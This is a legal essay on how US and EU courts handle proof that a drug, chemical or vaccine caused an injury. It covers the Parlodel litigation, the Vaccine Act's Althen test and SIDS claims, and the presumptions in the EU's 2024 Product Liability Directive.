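Much of the evidence consisted of case reports, in journals and in the FDA's files, of women who had fallen ill after taking the drug. In *Glastetter v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2001), the Eighth Circuit objected that doctors who write such reports make little attempt to exclude other causes and often leave out relevant facts. *Rider v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2002) concerned two more women with haemorrhagic strokes. Judge Roney, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, distinguished bare report forms from detailed accounts in which a doctor had worked through other possible causes. He allowed that the detailed accounts can support other proof, but they ordinarily cannot prove causation by themselves, because the patient's reaction may be peculiar to her or have a cause that nobody has thought of.

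Kulig did not claim that case reports could prove causation. He testified that they matter because nobody would suspect a drug of causing strokes if no doctor had ever seen a stroke after it, a passage Judge Webber quoted in the trial ruling in *Glastetter v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2000). Case reports are therefore a reason to investigate. In *Caraker v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2001), Judge Gilbert accepted that an "overwhelming amount" of reports linking one specific drug to one specific injury might prove general causation, but found that the Parlodel reports were few and concerned many different injuries. In *Soldo v. Sandoz* (2003), a Pennsylvania judge who appointed three independent medical experts to assess the plaintiffs' methods also rejected case reports as a basis for blaming the drug for a brain haemorrhage. Hollingsworth LLP (2020), the law firm that defended Sandoz,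 cites that ruling.

The reports of dechallenge and rechallenge were harder to dismiss. Kulig called them critical for very rare reactions. The Eighth Circuit agreed that they are "substantially more valuable" than ordinary case reports, because the doctor compares a patient's reaction with the same patient's earlier one, and Roney likened them to controlled studies with a single subject. But neither of the two reports that the *Rider* plaintiffs stressed involved a stroke. In one, a woman's coronary artery narrowed when she took the drug again. In the other, a woman felt weakness in her left arm and leg after her first dose and again when she took the drug in front of her doctor, but two neurologists who examined her thought her symptoms were most likely psychosomatic. Roney therefore held that the reports were not reliable evidence that Parlodel causes strokes.

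This objection is correct, but no plaintiff could have met it. A burst blood vessel does not heal when a patient stops a drug, and no doctor would give the drug again to see whether another vessel bursts. Rechallenge can test only the earlier steps, such as whether the drug narrows an artery or raises blood pressure. The plaintiffs needed separate evidence linking these effects to haemorrhage, and Roney found that they had none.

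For the first step, the narrowing of blood vessels, they relied partly on tests of bromocriptine on the hind legs of dogs, the tails of rats and the tongues of sheep. The dog experiment suggested that the drug narrows vessels when their resistance to blood flow is low and widens them when it is high. Resistance is low just after childbirth, which would explain why a drug best known for lowering blood pressure might raise it in new mothers. But nobody had designed the studies to look for strokes, and some used nearly poisonous doses, an isolated vein, or animals whose spinal cords had been destroyed. Pedro Jose, who proposed a detailed version of the theory for the Hollanders, admitted that he had "bits and pieces" of proof and that no one had tested them together.

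The plaintiffs also argued from the effects of chemically related compounds. Several ergot compounds narrow blood vessels, and bromocriptine differs from one natural ergot compound only by an added bromine atom. Kulig thought one atom was unlikely to reverse the core property of such a large molecule. Gilbert called this "guilt by association", and every appeals court that considered the argument pointed out that a small change in a molecule can radically change its effects. Two of bromocriptine's widely reported effects, widened blood vessels and low blood pressure, gave specific grounds for doubting the comparison.

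Finally, the plaintiffs cited the FDA's withdrawal of approval. The agency had written that the drug "may lead to" serious harm in a small number of women. It had asked whether that possibility was worth accepting for a drug of limited benefit when breast binding and mild painkillers would suffice. A regulator can sensibly withdraw approval even when the probability of harm is well under 50%, so the courts gave the decision little or no weight as proof of causation.

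The experts insisted on taking the evidence together. They told Gilbert that most of the pieces proved little individually but that the completed "jigsaw puzzle" made them 90% certain. When Gilbert asked where the 90% came from, Kulig said that nobody had ever asked him that before. The Eighth Circuit also considered the evidence as a whole and found it no stronger than its parts. Several independent clues can together justify a conclusion that none would justify alone, but many of these pieces concerned the same early step, whether the drug narrows blood vessels, and left the later steps unsupported. The medical textbooks on the plaintiffs' side were not independent either, since several of them relied on the same case reports.

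### The Alabama ruling that admitted the evidence

In *Globetti v. Sandoz Pharms. Corp* (2000), Magistrate Judge Putnam had most of this material before him and ruled the other way. He first accepted the finding of Melissa Globetti's doctors that a coronary artery spasm had caused her heart attack. Imaging had shown no clot, tear or blockage in the artery. A defence expert blamed a ruptured fatty deposit instead, but Putnam considered that a dispute for the jury.

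He then considered whether the drug had caused the spasm. In 1993, a French doctor named Larrazet published an experiment on a 32-year-old woman who had a heart attack nine days after giving birth, while taking bromocriptine. A month after she stopped taking it, she agreed to take 2.5 milligrams under observation, the same dose that Globetti had taken twice a day. Two hours later, imaging showed a spasm blocking 70% of her right coronary artery, although she felt no pain. She seems to be the patient whose narrowed artery Roney later set aside in *Rider*. Globetti also relied on Dr Waller, a specialist in diseased heart tissue, who had examined the heart of a woman who died of a heart attack while taking Parlodel. Waller found healthy arteries with no clot or fatty deposit, but with bands in the artery wall that indicated a spasm.

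Putnam agreed that a population study might be the best evidence but considered it impractical. Heart attacks occur in new mothers at a rate of 1 to 1.5 per 100,000 births, so a study of a million women would find only 10 to 15 cases. He thought the plaintiffs had brought the best evidence available.

His arithmetic is right for a study that follows women forward in time. By the formula for such studies, detecting a doubled risk would take about 1.6 to 2.4 million women in each group. But a case-control study would have been much smaller. Americans had roughly 55 million births while the FDA approved the drug for this use, so mothers took it after about one birth in six. With exposure that common, about 190 women who had heart attacks and 190 who had not would be enough. At Putnam's rate, finding 190 cases would mean including every such heart attack in the country for three to five years.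 The study would have been slow and expensive but possible, and a manufacturer was better able to pay for it than a patient.

### Where the courts part

Some of the apparent conflict between *Rider* and *Globetti* arises because the injuries differed, and a judge could agree with both rulings. A coronary spasm can cause a heart attack directly, so Larrazet's experiment tested nearly all of Globetti's theory. For a haemorrhagic stroke, the same spasm would be only the first step. The plaintiffs in *Rider* still had to prove that the drug raised blood pressure throughout the body, and by enough to burst a vessel. They tried to do so with evidence about ischaemic strokes, which Roney called the "most untenable link" because the two kinds of stroke have different biological mechanisms. He distinguished *Globetti* on this ground, along with a later ruling, *Brasher v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corp*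 (2001), in which Putnam admitted evidence that the drug had caused an ischaemic stroke.

The courts disagreed about whether bromocriptine narrows human blood vessels at all. Putnam thought the animal studies had "powerfully established" that it does, particularly after childbirth, but the Eighth Circuit called this unproven. The two courts also cited the same textbook, the second edition of Ellenhorn's *Medical Toxicology*, for opposing positions. Putnam listed it among the works that name the drug as a risk factor for heart attacks after childbirth, while the Eighth Circuit cited a table in it as concluding that bromocriptine does not narrow blood vessels. In *Caraker*, the plaintiffs' experts complained that the study cited for that table entry did not support it.

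They also differed over how sure an expert has to be. Putnam thought that earlier judges who excluded Parlodel experts had demanded scientific certainty, when *Daubert* requires only "good grounds". The *Glastetter* opinion gives him some support, since the Eighth Circuit looked for proof "to an acceptable degree of medical certainty". *Rider* is harder to criticise in this way, because Roney objected that particular steps had no reliable evidence behind them, and tolerating more uncertainty would not supply that evidence. Putnam let the jury decide whether Globetti's heart attack had another cause. Under the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, a judge in his position would first have to find it more likely than not that her doctors had reliably ruled out the alternatives.

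Deference to trial judges on appeal explains much of the rest. The Eighth Circuit thought the rechallenge reports were "more potent proof" than Judge Webber had, but still affirmed his ruling. Henry acknowledged the "counter-intuitive effect" that courts relying on essentially the same science may reach different results. He cited a January 2002 count in which eight Parlodel suits had survived a challenge to their experts and seven rulings had upheld such a challenge. *Hollander*, *Glastetter* and *Rider* therefore establish that a judge may exclude this evidence but is not required to.

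### The arguments and the replies to them

One argument for the stricter view is that doctors can treat an illness without knowing its cause, and the Parlodel cases support it. Hollander's stroke puzzled her doctors, but surgeons opened her skull, removed the clot and saved her. Globetti's first cardiologist believed that her spasm had been spontaneous, but he noted a possible link with Parlodel, and that suspicion was enough for him to advise her to avoid the drug. The trial judge in *Rider* similarly distinguished clinical practice, in which doctors must act on incomplete data, from scientific method. Henry thought the Hollanders' data "might well raise serious concerns in conscientious clinicians" but still upheld the exclusion of their experts.

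Defenders of clinical reasoning reply that some professionals do investigate outside causes as part of their ordinary work. Kulig testified that toxicologists, regulators and drug companies all assess suspected drug reactions in much the way he did, and he believed that Sandoz's own monitoring centre in Basel did too. Treatment sometimes also depends on identifying the cause, as Westberry's did. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses clinical reasoning as guesswork, but it is weaker evidence that the conclusions are accurate, because a monitoring centre can flag a harmless drug as a precaution.

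A more serious argument is that coincidence and causation look the same in a single case. At Putnam's rate, about 90 to 135 of 9 million users would have a heart attack after giving birth even if the drug were harmless. Some of those heart attacks would fall within the two-week course, and any of them could become a case report. For strokes, Sandoz relied on a 1996 study in which the risk after childbirth was 28.3 times the risk in women who were not pregnant. If a woman has a stroke a week after delivery and a week into a course of Parlodel, the timing fits either childbirth or the drug as the cause.

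Kulig objected that the researchers had not separated out the women who took bromocriptine or who had eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The drug might therefore have contributed to the background risk that Sandoz was blaming, but it could hardly explain the whole increase. If one mother in six took the drug, it would have to multiply the risk about 165 times to do so. According to Roney, the *Rider* plaintiffs offered four population studies. Three appeared to find no relationship or a negative one, the fourth may have suggested a positive one, and none of the results was statistically significant. Such weak studies cannot exclude a modest risk, though they would probably have detected an enormous one.

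Coincidence is a less convincing explanation when the evidence goes beyond timing. A spasm that appears on an image two hours after a test dose, in a woman who had been well for a month, is much less likely to be chance than a headache some days into a prescription. Sandoz used the coincidence argument in 1987, when it wrote that it had received fewer reports than one would expect "even in the absence of any drug effect". But doctors report only some of the reactions they see, and nobody knew what share had reached Sandoz, so the number of reports, whether low or high, was poor proof of safety or harm.

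The remaining argument is that if juries hold manufacturers liable on weak evidence, they may withdraw products that are useful to the public. Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin in 1983 because of the cost of lawsuits, although the FDA had not found it unsafe. Pregnant women in the United States then had no approved drug with the same combination of ingredients until 2013. Strict gatekeeping reduces this risk by ending weak cases before an expensive trial.

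Those who favour a lower bar can answer that when courts reject sound claims, injured people go without compensation and manufacturers have less reason to issue warnings. How much the public loses from a mistaken verdict against a manufacturer also depends on the product. Parlodel had limited benefit as a milk suppressant and was easy to replace. In 1994 a Kentucky jury awarded nearly $2 million, about half of it in punitive damages, to a woman who had suffered a stroke. Sandoz gave up marketing the drug for milk suppression because of the FDA's proceedings, not the verdict, and doctors could still prescribe it for Parkinson's disease and other conditions. Rule 702 also directs judges to decide whether an expert is reliable, and the product's usefulness has no bearing on that. The argument about public loss is therefore better suited to a legislature choosing a liability rule than to a judge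 assessing a witness.

### Timing, dose and background risk

Courts that take the stricter view have also set rules that apply to other products. In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case, the Texas Supreme Court threw out a verdict for a child born with a limb defect. Under *Havner*, plaintiffs who rely on population studies to prove that a product probably caused their injury need statistically significant studies that show more than a doubling of the risk. They must also resemble the people in the studies, with a similar dose and a similar interval before the illness, and must rule out other plausible causes. The court said it did not intend to make a relative risk of 2 a litmus test. *Havner* concerns whether evidence is sufficient, not whether it is admissible.

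In *Moore v. Ashland Chemical* (1998), the full Fifth Circuit upheld the exclusion of a doctor's opinion that a chemical spill had caused a delivery driver's lasting breathing disorder. The symptoms began soon after the driver cleaned up the spill in his truck. The doctor relied on that timing and on a safety data sheet that warned of harm to the lungs, much the same evidence that Westberry's doctor had used successfully. The court gave timing alone little weight without an established scientific connection between the chemical and the illness, and noted that the doctor did not know what level of exposure would cause the harm described on the sheet.

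The Eleventh Circuit went further on dose in *McClain v. Metabolife* (2005), when it overturned a verdict for people who blamed strokes and a heart attack on a diet supplement containing ephedra. Under its ruling, the parties argue only about specific causation if doctors already recognise that the substance is toxic and causes the kind of harm alleged. Otherwise, the plaintiff must also prove general causation, including the level of exposure that is hazardous to people generally. The court also required attention to background risk, meaning how often the disease occurs in people who were never exposed. Without that baseline, an expert can hardly tell a real association from a coincidence.

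Both circuits returned to the subject in 2026. In May, the Fifth Circuit issued Chief Judge Elrod's opinion in *Ruffin v. BP Exploration & Production* (2026), replacing one it had published the year before. Floyd Ruffin spent five months cleaning Louisiana's shoreline after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and doctors diagnosed him with prostate cancer five years later. BP wanted a rule that an expert must state the minimum dose that causes the disease. Elrod rejected that rule, writing that it is enough for the expert to show reliably that the chemical can cause the disease at levels a person "could realistically have experienced", and that the expert may give a range. Westberry, who could describe the footprints in the talc but had no air measurements, would have had a better chance under this standard than under BP's.

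Ruffin lost anyway. His expert, the epidemiologist Benjamin Rybicki, blamed a family of more than 200 chemicals found in crude oil, but conceded that probably only one, benzo(a)pyrene, is known to cause cancer. Neither he nor Ruffin claimed that Ruffin had been exposed to benzo(a)pyrene. Rybicki's evidence on that chemical mostly concerned cancer in general, while his evidence on prostate cancer mostly concerned the whole family. This resembles the gap in *Rider* between a narrowed artery and a burst one. Rybicki also estimated that exposure at work raises the risk of prostate cancer by a factor of 1.5 to 2. By the formula (RR − 1) / RR, exposure would account for between a third and a half of the cases among exposed workers. That falls short of *Havner*, which requires the risk to more than double. The court did not reach this point, because it stopped at general causation.

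Two months later, the Eleventh Circuit ruled against people who blamed multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and similar illnesses on solvents from a Lockheed Martin plant in Orlando. In *Davis v. Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2026), Judge Brasher wrote that experts prove general causation through "three primary methodologies": epidemiological evidence, the relationship between dose and response, and background risk. One expert for the plaintiffs said he had weighed all the evidence, but did not explain how he had sorted the studies or ranked rival explanations. He applied the Bradford Hill criteria to only one study, in a single sentence. The Third, Sixth and Seventh Circuits also let judges exclude experts who apply those criteria superficially. Another expert for the plaintiffs relied on higher death rates in a postcode near the plant. Brasher rejected the comparison because it counted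 deaths instead of cases of disease, and because nobody knew how much solvent people in either area had been exposed to.

The three primary methods do not include ruling out other causes, rechallenge or a known mechanism. Brasher's opinion does mention biological plausibility and the effect of ending an exposure, which are two of the nine Bradford Hill criteria, but only as help in deciding whether an association already found in a population is causal. A plaintiff with no such association can still cite *Rider* for the principle that other evidence may be enough, and one panel of the Eleventh Circuit cannot overrule that case. The dose-response relationship is the only one of the three methods that could be used without population data, because toxicologists can measure it in animals. The plaintiffs in *Rider* also had animal studies, but they lost partly because no expert gave a reason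 to believe that the drug would affect the blood vessels of a dog and a woman in the same way.

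## The case for lowering the standard of proof instead

Supporters and critics of clinical evidence both ask whether the evidence shows that a product probably caused an illness. When science cannot answer that question, a legislature can instead decide who should bear the loss, and set the standard of proof accordingly. A claimant may then receive money on weak evidence without anyone having to call it strong. The US Congress took this approach for some vaccine injuries in 1986, and the European Union has adopted a version for defective products.

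### The US vaccine injury programme

Before 1986, Americans who blamed a vaccine for an injury had to sue the manufacturer. Congress found that these lawsuits were slow and expensive and sometimes left injured people with nothing. The lawsuits also gave manufacturers, who were struggling to buy insurance, a reason to stop making vaccines. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act therefore created a no-fault fund. A claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury, but not that the vaccine was defective or that the manufacturer was careless.

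The claim is against the Secretary of Health and Human Services. A special master, an official of the Court of Federal Claims who specialises in vaccine cases, decides it. Either side can appeal to a judge of that court, and then to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. A tax on vaccines pays for the awards. The Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the programme, gives the rate as $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is $2.25 (HRSA, 2025). The fund covers medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable lawyers' fees, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death.

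One of the two ways to prove causation under the Vaccine Act is to use the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists particular injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each must begin. Anaphylaxis within four hours of a tetanus shot is one example. If an injury matches the Table, the special master must presume that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves that something else did. The government can't rely on an "idiopathic, unexplained, unknown" cause, so the presumption stands when no other cause can be identified. In *Wendell*, by contrast, the family's main obstacle was that many lymphomas have no known cause.

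A claimant whose injury is not on the Table must prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence, as in an ordinary lawsuit. Most of the legal argument has been about these claims. The Institute of Medicine reviewed the research on many suspected vaccine injuries and, for most of them, could not tell whether the vaccine was the cause.

### The three steps of Althen

Margaret Althen, 49, received tetanus and hepatitis A vaccines in March 1997. Eighteen days later she had a headache and blurred vision, and within another four days she lost the sight in her right eye. Inflammation later spread to her brain. A neurologist testified that the tetanus vaccine had caused her illness. The special master rejected her claim because she had no peer-reviewed literature suggesting a link between the two.

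Judge Mayer held that this was the wrong test in the Federal Circuit's *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005). The Act allows a claimant to rely on medical records or medical opinion, so a special master cannot insist on published research. A claimant must instead show three things, each by a preponderance of the evidence:

1. **A medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury.** This is close to general causation. The theory needs a reputable medical or scientific explanation, but an expert's testimony can supply it.
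2. **A logical account of how the vaccination led to this particular injury.** This is specific causation, and concerns what happened in the claimant's own body.
3. **A proximate temporal relationship.** The injury must have begun at a time that fits the theory. An autoimmune reaction that takes days to develop, for example, could not explain symptoms that began within minutes.

If the claimant shows all three, the government has to prove that an unrelated factor caused the injury. Mayer wrote that neither timing nor a "simplistic elimination" of other causes is enough by itself, but that Congress had created a system in which "close calls regarding causation are resolved in favor of injured claimants". Althen won, although the court acknowledged that medicine had not proved any link between the tetanus vaccine and injuries like hers.

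That result is hard to reconcile with the standard the court said it was applying. If nobody has established that a vaccine can cause a disease, one neurologist's opinion is weak evidence that it probably did. The Table openly requires the special master to presume causation as a matter of policy, whereas the court in *Althen* kept the ordinary standard in name but accepted less evidence to meet it. The Federal Circuit still uses the three steps, and applied them to a claim about multiple sclerosis in *Townsend v. HHS* (2026).

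### Rechallenge and the treating doctors in Capizzano

Rose Capizzano received her second dose of hepatitis B vaccine in May 1998. She developed a rash within hours and stiff, painful joints within days, and doctors diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis. The chief special master split her claim into two questions. He found that the vaccine can cause rheumatoid arthritis, because other patients who had reacted to one dose got worse after another. He rejected her expert's account of the mechanism, but he considered this rechallenge evidence so strong that he did not need to know how the vaccine causes the disease.

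He then ruled that she had not proved that the vaccine caused her own arthritis. To prove it, he said, she needed epidemiological studies, a rechallenge of her own, a biological or genetic marker, or general acceptance among doctors that the vaccine causes the disease. She had none of these. She could not have had a rechallenge, because her doctor had heard about the other patients and decided not to give her the third dose.

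In *Capizzano v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2006), Judge Schall of the Federal Circuit held that the list of four was too restrictive. Four of Capizzano's doctors blamed the vaccine, and Schall said the special master should have considered their opinions, even though they relied partly on timing. He thought treating doctors are likely to be in the best position to judge cause and effect in a patient. He also allowed the same evidence to count towards more than one of the three steps. The court sent the case back for a new decision without awarding compensation.

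The second and third steps can then rest on the same fact. If a special master finds that a vaccine can cause a disease and that the patient fell ill soon after being vaccinated, a doctor who reasons from those two findings adds little. Schall accepted that some people will develop arthritis just after a vaccination by chance, but answered that this possibility does not prevent a finding that the vaccine was the more likely cause.

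Whether the vaccine more likely than not caused a patient's arthritis depends on how often the vaccine causes arthritis, which nobody knew. Suppose that 40 in 100,000 adults develop rheumatoid arthritis each year. About 8 in every million vaccinated adults would then develop it by chance within a week of a dose. A case that begins in that week is more likely than not due to the vaccine only if the vaccine causes more than 8 extra cases per million vaccinated adults in the same week. Rechallenge in a few patients can suggest that the vaccine sometimes causes arthritis, but it can't show how often.

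Schall still allowed a claim to fail at the second step if the patient's records and doctors do not point to the vaccine, or if coincidence or another cause is too probable. Ten years later, in *Moriarty v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2016), the court vacated the denial of a claim for a child with a seizure disorder. According to Justia's summary, a physician's opinion can in certain cases prove the second step once the claimant has proved the other two. But a favourable finding in one case does not bind the special master in the next. In August 2026 a court upheld the rejection of a claim that hepatitis B or flu vaccine had caused another woman's rheumatoid arthritis, according to LAW.co's *Cote v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2026).

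### Where the courts drew the line

Molly Moberly was four months old when she had her second DPT vaccination, against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two days later she had two brief seizures, and she went on to develop a seizure disorder that drugs could not control. The Federal Circuit upheld the rejection of her claim in *Moberly v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2010).

Her expert, Marcel Kinsbourne, cited a British study that had found an association between DPT and certain neurological injuries soon after vaccination. But Molly's first seizures were milder than those in the study, and her prolonged ones came too late. He also proposed that one component of the vaccine had helped pertussis toxin cross from the blood into the brain. No peer-reviewed study had tested that step, and he conceded that nothing suggested it had happened in Molly. Finally, he relied on her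 good health before the vaccination, the timing, and the lack of any other explanation.

Judge Bryson wrote that the family seemed to want a standard closer to a "plausible" or "possible" link, which Congress had not adopted. He explained that the Act relaxes the standard of proof for injuries on the Table and holds everyone else to the standard of an ordinary lawsuit. Special masters may also consider whether an expert's theory is reliable, and may use the *Daubert* factors to do so. The government's expert had warned that Kinsbourne's approach would blame the vaccine for every case of epilepsy in which a seizure happened to follow vaccination.

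A year earlier the same court had ruled for another child, Enrique Andreu, who also had seizures shortly after a DPT shot. His lawyers had similar evidence about the study and the toxin. Bryson distinguished the cases because Enrique's own doctors had blamed the vaccine "unequivocally", while Molly's had not, and because the government's expert in Enrique's case had not disputed that the toxin theory was plausible. The first difference at least concerns the patient, but the second is an accident of litigation, because a witness's concession has no bearing on whether a toxin can enter an infant's brain.

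*Boatmon v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2019) concerned sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the diagnosis when an infant's death remains unexplained after a full investigation. J.B. Boatmon had five vaccines at his four-month check-up, reportedly developed a fever that evening, and died the next day. His parents' expert, Douglas Miller, relied on an existing theory that SIDS occurs when a vulnerable infant is exposed to an outside stress at a critical stage of development. Miller added that vaccines could be that stress. He said they make the immune system release signalling proteins called cytokines, which reach the brain and weaken the reflex that wakes a sleeping baby when carbon dioxide builds up.

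The special master awarded compensation, but the Court of Federal Claims reversed the award and the Federal Circuit agreed. The special master had asked only for a reasonable theory, whereas the parents needed "sound and reliable" proof, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Circuit Strikes Vaccine Act Award for SIDS Death* (2019). They also had to show that J.B. was vulnerable. The autopsy had not examined the relevant area, but they argued that he probably had a particular brainstem defect because 50% to 70% of infants who die of SIDS have it. midpage's summary of *Boatmon v. HHS* (2019) records that the court refused to accept a statistical likelihood alone as proof about one child.

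That can be consistent with the civil standard, even though a 60% probability is enough to meet it, because the defect was only one step in the causal argument. If there was a 60% chance that J.B. had the defect, and a 60% chance that vaccines would trigger death in an infant who did, the chance of both would be 36%, which would not meet the standard.

In the Federal Circuit's *Nunez v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2020), another four-month-old had died the morning after his vaccinations, and this time the autopsy found a defective brainstem. Miller gave the same theory. The special master accepted the government expert's reply that a defective brainstem could not respond to cytokines in the way Miller described. She also found too little evidence that the cytokines could get into the brain. The appeals court upheld her decision.

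Judge Newman dissented, arguing that the law should decide which side bears the uncertainty. She wrote that SIDS is not a cause of death but "an announcement that the cause is unknown". When a healthy baby dies within hours of vaccination, she argued, a connection is reasonably possible, and the government should have to disprove it. The majority answered that a lack of evidence does not reverse the burden of proof. In practice, Newman's rule would require the government to pay for almost every SIDS death that closely followed a vaccination, because the government cannot rely on an unknown cause and SIDS by definition has no known one.

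### How a fund changes the cost of a mistake

Newman's position is easier to defend for a fund than for a lawsuit, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the vaccine caused the injury, *A* the cost of wrongly refusing a claim, and *B* the cost of wrongly paying one. Refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *A*, and paying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. It is better to pay when

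p > B / (A + B)

If wrongly refusing a claim is as bad as wrongly paying one, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. In a lawsuit, a wrongful payment harms a blameless manufacturer and possibly leads to the loss of a useful product, as happened with Bendectin. It does less harm under a compensation fund, which blames no manufacturer and spreads the expense over every dose. A wrongful refusal may also be worse, since the state encouraged the person to be vaccinated partly for other people's benefit. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold falls to 25%.

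Congress never wrote a figure like that into the Act for injuries that are not on the Table. In the Federal Circuit's *White v. HHS* (2025), the claimant argued that the evidence was in "equipoise", or evenly balanced, and that this guaranteed compensation. The court disagreed, so "close calls" does not mean that a claimant is sure to win when the evidence is tied.

In practice, settlements do much of what a lower standard of proof would do. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) counts 1,713 petitions resolved between June 2024 and November 2025, of which 1,452, or about 85%, ended in compensation. The government conceded only 592 of the compensated cases and settled 691, nearly half. A settlement can reflect the chance of losing without anyone deciding whether the vaccine caused the injury. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but the public cannot tell how probable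 causation was in any of the settled cases.

About half of the programme's decided claims have succeeded. HRSA (2026) reports 13,310 compensable claims, 13,360 dismissals and about $5.6 billion in payments since 1988.

A no-fault fund can still be strict. A separate US programme covers emergency countermeasures, such as COVID-19 vaccines during the pandemic, and its statute requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" of causation. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, or under 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some of the rest failed for other reasons, such as missing medical records, so the standard of proof does not explain the whole difference.

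### Hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis in Europe

European courts have faced the same uncertainty in lawsuits against manufacturers, where no fund covers the cost of mistakes. A Frenchman known as J.W. was vaccinated against hepatitis B in 1998 and 1999 and was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis about a year later. He and his family sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, in 2006, and he died in 2011. The Paris appeal court rejected the claim, and France's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what kind of proof EU law allowed.

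The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive leaves the rules of evidence to national law. French judges can infer a fact from circumstantial evidence that is "serious, specific and consistent". In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *N. W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD and Others* (2017), the court held that they could use this method even without scientific consensus. Three facts might together be enough:

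- the disease appeared soon after the vaccination;
- neither the patient nor the patient's family had a history of it;
- there were a significant number of reported cases after the same vaccine.

The court held that requiring proof from medical research would make a claim practically impossible when the research is inconclusive, which would defeat the purpose of the directive. But it also barred national courts from automatically finding causation whenever a fixed set of facts was present. Such a rule would shift the burden of proof from the patient to the manufacturer, contrary to the directive, and could lead a judge to find causation before weighing the manufacturer's evidence, including the scientific evidence. The judge has to decide in each case whether the vaccine is the most plausible explanation.

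Even that test may be lower than the American one. If three possible causes have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the first is the most plausible but is still probably not the cause.

The three facts are also a poor way to distinguish harm from coincidence. Suppose 10 million adults receive a harmless vaccine, and 5 in every 100,000 adults develop multiple sclerosis each year. About 80 of those vaccinated will develop it within two months of vaccination. Most will have no family history of the disease, and together they may produce a significant number of reports. According to Allen & Overy's *CJEU vaccine ruling*, the ruling applies where research "neither establishes nor rules out" a link. But KSL noted in its report on the decision that numerous studies had found no relationship between this vaccine and multiple sclerosis. A judge who treated those studies as an absence of evidence would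 be compensating for a gap that did not exist. The Court of Justice left the French courts to assess the evidence and decide the family's claim.

### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The EU has since written some presumptions into legislation. Directive 2024/2853, adopted in October 2024, replaces the 1985 directive for products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so the *Sanofi Pasteur* ruling will matter for years. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

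Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. Article 10 keeps the general rule that the claimant proves the defect, the damage and the causal link, but requires courts to make presumptions in some situations:

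- They presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- They presume the causal link if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- They presume the defect, the causal link or both if, despite disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely.

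The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions.

For a rare or unstudied harm, the last presumption matters most, because a court cannot call an illness typical of a defect if nobody knows what the defect typically does. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the link between a drug and the onset of an illness as an example of complexity. A claimant must explain the difficulty to the court but does not have to prove it.

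The effect of the presumption will depend largely on the word "likely", which the directive does not define. If it means more than 50%, a claimant who meets the condition has already proved the point by the American standard, and the presumption adds little. If it means something less, the directive lowers the standard of proof. In countries such as France and Germany, a civil judge must traditionally be convinced of a fact, which can require more than a probability just over 50%, so the presumption could help a claimant there even if "likely" means more than 50%.

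Article 10 also differs from the automatic rule that the Court of Justice barred, because no list of medical facts triggers its presumption. A national court must consider all the circumstances before it presumes anything because of scientific complexity.

### Coincidence, trust and who pays

The most obvious objection to a lower standard is that it pays people whose illness was a coincidence. With a threshold of 25%, up to three-quarters of the payments near that threshold would go to people whom the vaccine had not harmed. Defenders can accept this because fewer real injuries would be missed, but the resulting unfairness is harder to defend. Two people may have the same arthritis from the same unknown cause, and only the one who was recently vaccinated would be paid. If the aim is to help sick people whatever made them ill, general disability insurance would do it more fairly. There must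 be some reason to believe that a vaccine fund's claimants are different, so the fund still has to require some evidence of causation.

A related worry is that the public will read an award as an official finding that a vaccine is dangerous. Respectful Insolence's *No, vaccines do not cause sudden infant death syndrome* (2017), a blog post about the original *Boatmon* award, argued that the special master had misread the epidemiological data in a way that made a speculative theory seem plausible. The author was surprised that anti-vaccine activists had not made more of the decision. The Court of Federal Claims reversed the award the next year, but could not undo the publicity it had already received.

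Refusing to pay may also damage trust. In *Nunez*, Newman recalled that some parents had withheld vaccinations because they feared unpredictable injuries, and that this was one reason for the Act. There is little data to support either side of this argument, but the programme's figures are somewhat reassuring. Of the claims filed between 2006 and 2024, 11,050 had led to compensation, against more than 5 billion doses distributed. That is about 2 per million doses, although HRSA puts it at approximately 1, and the rate includes any coincidental illnesses that the fund paid for.

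Being open about the policy would make it easier to explain that a payment is not a scientific finding, but it would not protect the policy from politics. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can change the Vaccine Injury Table by regulation. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a longtime anti-vaccine activist who has started a new initiative on vaccine injuries, as Aboulenein reports in *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*. A secretary who added injuries to the table without good evidence could present the resulting awards as proof that vaccines cause those injuries.

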